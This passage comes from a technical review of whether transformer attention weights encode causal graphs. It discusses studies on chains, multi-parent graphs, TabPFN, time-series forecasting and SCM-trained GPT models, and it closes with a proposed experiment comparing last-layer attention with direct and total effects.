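G(3, 1) = 0 - 99 × 99 = -9,801.

The largest arrow in G is not in the true graph. The independence tests instead miss a true edge, the one between positions 2 and 3. The rows for these positions overlap only through position 2's tiny weight on itself, so their correlation is 0.01 and the search deletes the edge. In a longer chain, the search would keep only the edge between tokens 1 and 2.

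The Intel method uses the last layer, which in this model is the second. There, the last position attends to tokens whose parent matches the last token. These tokens are evidence about the transition rule, but they don't cause the next token. Only the last token does, and it acts mainly through its query, which determines where the last position attends. Last-layer attention therefore matches neither direct nor total effects.

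Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, raise another objection to experiments of this kind. They distinguish causal mechanisms inside a model from causal processes behind its data, and argue that the two coincide here by design because a token's position determines its causes. In any chain, a head that has only learned to attend to the previous position will appear to identify the causes. They make the same objection to the Intel researchers' 2024 work, but it applies less well to Othello, since the earlier moves that make a move legal differ from game to game.

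### Several parents

Nichani and colleagues also trained models on graphs in which tokens have two or three parents. Each first-layer head learned to attend to one parent, so together the heads showed the whole graph. They had no proof that training leads to this result, because the heads must first become different from one another.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, proved a theorem for tokens with several parents, but with a different training objective. They first show that ordinary mutual information isn't enough. If the objective rewards every head for attending to the token with the highest mutual information, all the heads attend to the same parent, which they call head collapse. This happens because the objective scores each head separately, so attending to a different parent doesn't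 improve a second head's score. Next-token prediction does reward heads for attending to different parents, which may be why the heads in the 2024 experiments divided up the parents.

Their solution gives each head its own target. Let π_m(b | a) be the probability that a child has symbol b when its m-th parent has symbol a, averaged over the other parents. In the version with the strongest guarantee, the score of token j as the m-th parent of token i is the sum over all pairs of symbols of

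P(t_j = a) × π_m(b | a) × log[P(t_i = b, t_j = a) / (P(t_i = b) × P(t_j = a))].

This is highest at the m-th parent, where tokens i and j occur together in the way that π_m predicts. By the theorem, head m ends up putting nearly all its attention on that parent if the parents have different rules and the estimated scores are accurate enough.

Attention again identifies direct effects, but we can infer little about GPT from the theorem. The theorem's model has a single attention layer, whose weights depend only on position and not on the symbols. It isn't trained to predict tokens, and its objective already contains information about how each parent affects its child. The attention weights are in effect parameters that gradient ascent adjusts to find the largest of a set of scores. L doesn't exist for this model, because the mask stops positions from attending to themselves, so the diagonal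 of its attention matrix is zero.

In both studies, no single head shows all of a token's parents. Finding them all from the attention weights alone would require combining the heads, which the Intel method doesn't do.

### Direct causes in a tabular model

*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* (Li, Al Jorf and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of attention with effect sizes. It tested TabPFN v2, the tabular model mentioned earlier, on tables from 300 linear and 300 nonlinear SCMs, each with 5 to 12 variables. Direct effects had random signs and sizes between 0.5 and 2, and every noise term had a variance of 1. The model received 150 complete rows and had to predict the target, always the last variable in the causal order, in 50 more.

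They ranked the other variables by how much attention the target's token gave them, averaged over the layer's six heads. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen direct cause ranks above a randomly chosen variable that isn't one, so 0.5 is chance. For the linear SCMs, the results were:

| layer | predicting a category | predicting a number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
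| 4 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 11 (last) | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The best single head, in layer 10, reached 0.99. The nonlinear SCMs gave a similar profile. These results support using late attention to find direct causes, but not indirect ones. In the last layer, direct causes received an average weight of 0.276, while indirect causes and unrelated variables both received 0.076. If the weights measured total effects, they should differ between indirect causes, which normally affect the target, and unrelated variables, which do not.

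Li and colleagues found that attention correlated positively with direct effects in later layers and negatively with total effects in every layer. These correlations are harder to interpret than these averages. Li and colleagues say they used signed direct effects, but positive and negative causes got almost the same attention, 0.282 and 0.272 in the last layer. If attention depends only on the size of an effect and the signs are random, its correlation with signed effects should be close to zero, yet it reached 0.28 in layer 6. Perhaps the calculation used absolute sizes. If the total effects were signed, though, their negative correlation with attention would be weak evidence against reading attention as total effects, because attention weights can't be negative.

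They then raised the attention scores from the target to variables that a causal graph marked as relevant. On synthetic data whose distribution had shifted since training, this improved the AUROC of the model's predictions by a small but statistically significant 0.011. Using a random graph instead gave no improvement. The target's attention therefore affects what the model predicts.

The study is a limited test of the Intel proposal. TabPFN has no causal mask, so its attention matrix isn't triangular, and the results are for raw attention rather than L. The Intel method also needs every row of a single head to be right, but only the target's row was informative. Attention between the other variables identified causal arrows barely better than chance in individual heads, with an average AUROC of about 0.52, and a classifier that combined all six heads reached only 0.60 to 0.68.

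Putting the target last also means that none of the other variables are its effects. A good predictor should attend to a variable's effects as well as its causes. For example, wet ground helps predict whether it rained. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model attends to causes or to whatever predicts the target best.

### Forecasting time series

Wang and colleagues studied models closer to GPT. The models had a causal mask and were trained to predict the next values of several time series. The simulated systems usually had ten variables, each with about three direct causes on average. All causes came from earlier time steps.

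In their main theorem, they prove that a past value is a direct cause of the target if and only if changing it, with all other past values fixed, changes the target's predicted distribution. The theorem assumes faithfulness, a long enough window of past values, and no hidden variables that create dependence between a target and values that don't cause it. To apply it, they traced each prediction back through the whole network with a gradient-based method, averaged the size of each input's contribution over many samples, and kept the three strongest inputs for each variable.

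They scored the graphs by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported arrows that are real) with recall (the share of real arrows that the method reports). A perfect graph scores 1. Two of the conventional methods they compared were PCMCI, which uses independence tests, and DYNOTEARS, which fits a sparse linear graph:

| simulated system | transformer, gradient-based | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS |
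|---|---|---|---|
| linear, 10 variables | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| nonlinear, monotonic functions | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| nonlinear, small neural networks | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| linear, graph changes once, a million samples | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| linear, 10 hidden variables | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The low score with hidden variables comes from the rule for choosing arrows. Recall was 1.00, so the transformer's three strongest inputs for each variable included every real cause. But the rule always reports 30 arrows for ten variables, and these systems had only about 13 real arrows between observed variables. The rule also accounts for all of the errors in the first row, whereas the low scores on nonlinear systems reflect real mistakes.

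Wang and colleagues found raw attention a much better guide to the graph in one-layer models than in four-layer models. They plot the F1 scores for attention but list the other results in tables. On nonlinear systems and those with long delays, gradients recovered the graph more accurately from the four-layer models than from the one-layer models, so attention was less informative in the models that had learned more about the graph.

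Where attention matched the true graph, it matched direct effects, because the graph's arrows represent only direct effects. The experiments don't test whether larger attention weights correspond to larger effects.

Each of these models learned from a single simulated system, or from one that changed a few times, whereas GPT learns from text by millions of people on many subjects. Wang and colleagues also tested Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of time series, on simple linear data. It forecast well, but its gradient-based graphs were noisy until the researchers fine-tuned it on the system being studied.

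### Causal structure outside the attention weights

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a GPT-style model on text about linear Gaussian SCMs. According to a shorter conference version of the work, each SCM had four variables, and its six possible direct effects and four constants could each be -1, 0 or 1, giving 59,049 possible SCMs. The training text identified each SCM by an arbitrary four-letter code. Some strings listed values of the variables, with or without interventions, and others gave answers to counterfactual questions.

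For 1,000 of the SCMs, the model received only strings of the first kind. It could answer counterfactual questions about these SCMs with an average error of 0.016 in the predicted mean, compared with 2.24 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. The model must have learned something about how each SCM works from the listed values and applied a general method of counterfactual inference to that knowledge.

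Butkus and Kriegeskorte then looked for the SCM in the residual stream, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. They trained linear classifiers to read each direct effect from the vector at the last letter of the code. On SCMs that the classifiers hadn't seen, accuracy was at the chance level of about 33% in the first layer and between 64% and 72% in the last layer, depending on the effect. The model may store the information that the classifiers missed in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

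They also edited the vector. In one example, they changed it at layer 3 until the classifier predicted a direct effect of V1 on V2 that the SCM didn't have. The model's answers then matched the correct answers for an SCM with that effect. This suggests that the model uses the representation. However, the edit worked surprisingly well given that the classifier for that effect was only 40% accurate on new SCMs at layer 3.

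An attention graph at the last letter of the code couldn't show this structure, because the model has read only a word for the type of string and four letters by then. None of the four variables has appeared, so no attention weight can represent an effect of one on another. The model learned the SCM during training and uses the code to retrieve it. A model can therefore hold causal structure that its last-layer attention doesn't show. Attention between the variables' tokens later in the string might still reflect some of this structure, but the experiment didn't examine that.

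Mohammadpour and Franke found a similar division of labour in much smaller models, with two layers of one head each and 4,051 parameters. Their sequences consist of groups of three tokens. One token gives the value of a common cause, and the other two give its effects, each matching the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The three appear in random order, so position no longer reveals which is the cause.

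The predictions of the 45 trained models matched the independencies in the true graph. Once the cause had appeared, changing one effect altered the prediction of the other by no more than the models' usual error. Changing the cause shifted the prediction by 0.56 on average, close to the correct 0.60. The tokens' roles were visible in their embeddings, and a direction in the residual stream encoded the model's estimate of the common cause. Editing these representations changed the predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

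If both effects come before their cause, the model has to infer the cause from them. If each effect matches the cause with probability 0.9, two effects that agree make the cause's value about 99% certain. To predict that value, the model must bring the first effect's value to the second effect's position, which only attention can do. An arrow based on this attention weight would run from one effect to the other or from an effect to its cause, and the true graph contains neither arrow.

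### The missing test

No one appears to have published the obvious experiment, which is to train a GPT-style model on sequences from known linear SCMs, calculate L from its last layer and compare it with the true total effects. Yehezkel Rohekar and colleagues relate attention to linear SCMs with Gaussian noise, which are easy to simulate, and a model large enough for the test would take little compute to train.

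The earlier three-token example shows what might happen. Its direct effects are 0.5 from the first variable to the second, 0.6 from the second to the third, and 0.1 from the first to the third, so the first has a total effect of 0.4 on the third. A model that has read the first two values can predict the third in two ways:

X_3 ≈ 0.1 X_1 + 0.6 X_2

X_3 ≈ 0.4 U_1 + 0.6 U_2

The first formula uses direct effects and the values themselves. The second uses total effects and the noise terms, where U_1 = X_1 and U_2 = X_2 - 0.5 X_1. If X_1 is 2 and X_2 is 3, both noise terms are 2 and both formulas give 2.0. The two formulas always give the same prediction, so training for accuracy alone wouldn't favour either.

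The direct-effect solution seems easier to learn, because the model receives the values and not the noise terms. To use total effects, the model would first need an earlier layer to subtract from each value the part that earlier values predict. This is plausible, since the model learns to make such predictions anyway. The subtraction would also make the value vectors independent, as the total-effect reading requires. The experiment should therefore check the contents of the value vectors as well as the weights.

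Even the total-effect solution doesn't give the L that the theory requires. Ignoring the residual connection, position 2 would divide its attention between tokens 1 and 2 in one of these ways:

| solution | weight on token 1 | weight on token 2 | L(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct effects | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| total effects | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

If the nodes are the tokens the model reads, L(2, 1) should be the effect of the first variable on the second, which is 0.5. If they are the tokens it predicts, L(2, 1) should be the effect of the second variable on the third, which is 0.6. Neither solution gives either number. The one-step shift between reading and predicting causes the mismatch, so the experiment should try both labellings and compare each row of attention with the effects on the next token.

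The training data of Butkus and Kriegeskorte would need only modest changes. Removing the constants and the negative effects, which L can't represent, would leave 64 possible graphs. The strings would have to list the variables in causal order. Each string could still begin with a code for its SCM, so that the graph differs between strings and a head can't succeed by learning one fixed pattern. The experimenter could then compare L with both direct and total effects in every layer and head, and repeat the comparison with an untrained model and with a simple rule that gives nearby tokens more weight. If L predicted the total effects for codes that weren't used to choose the layer and head, and did so better than these baselines, the total-effect reading would have its first direct support.
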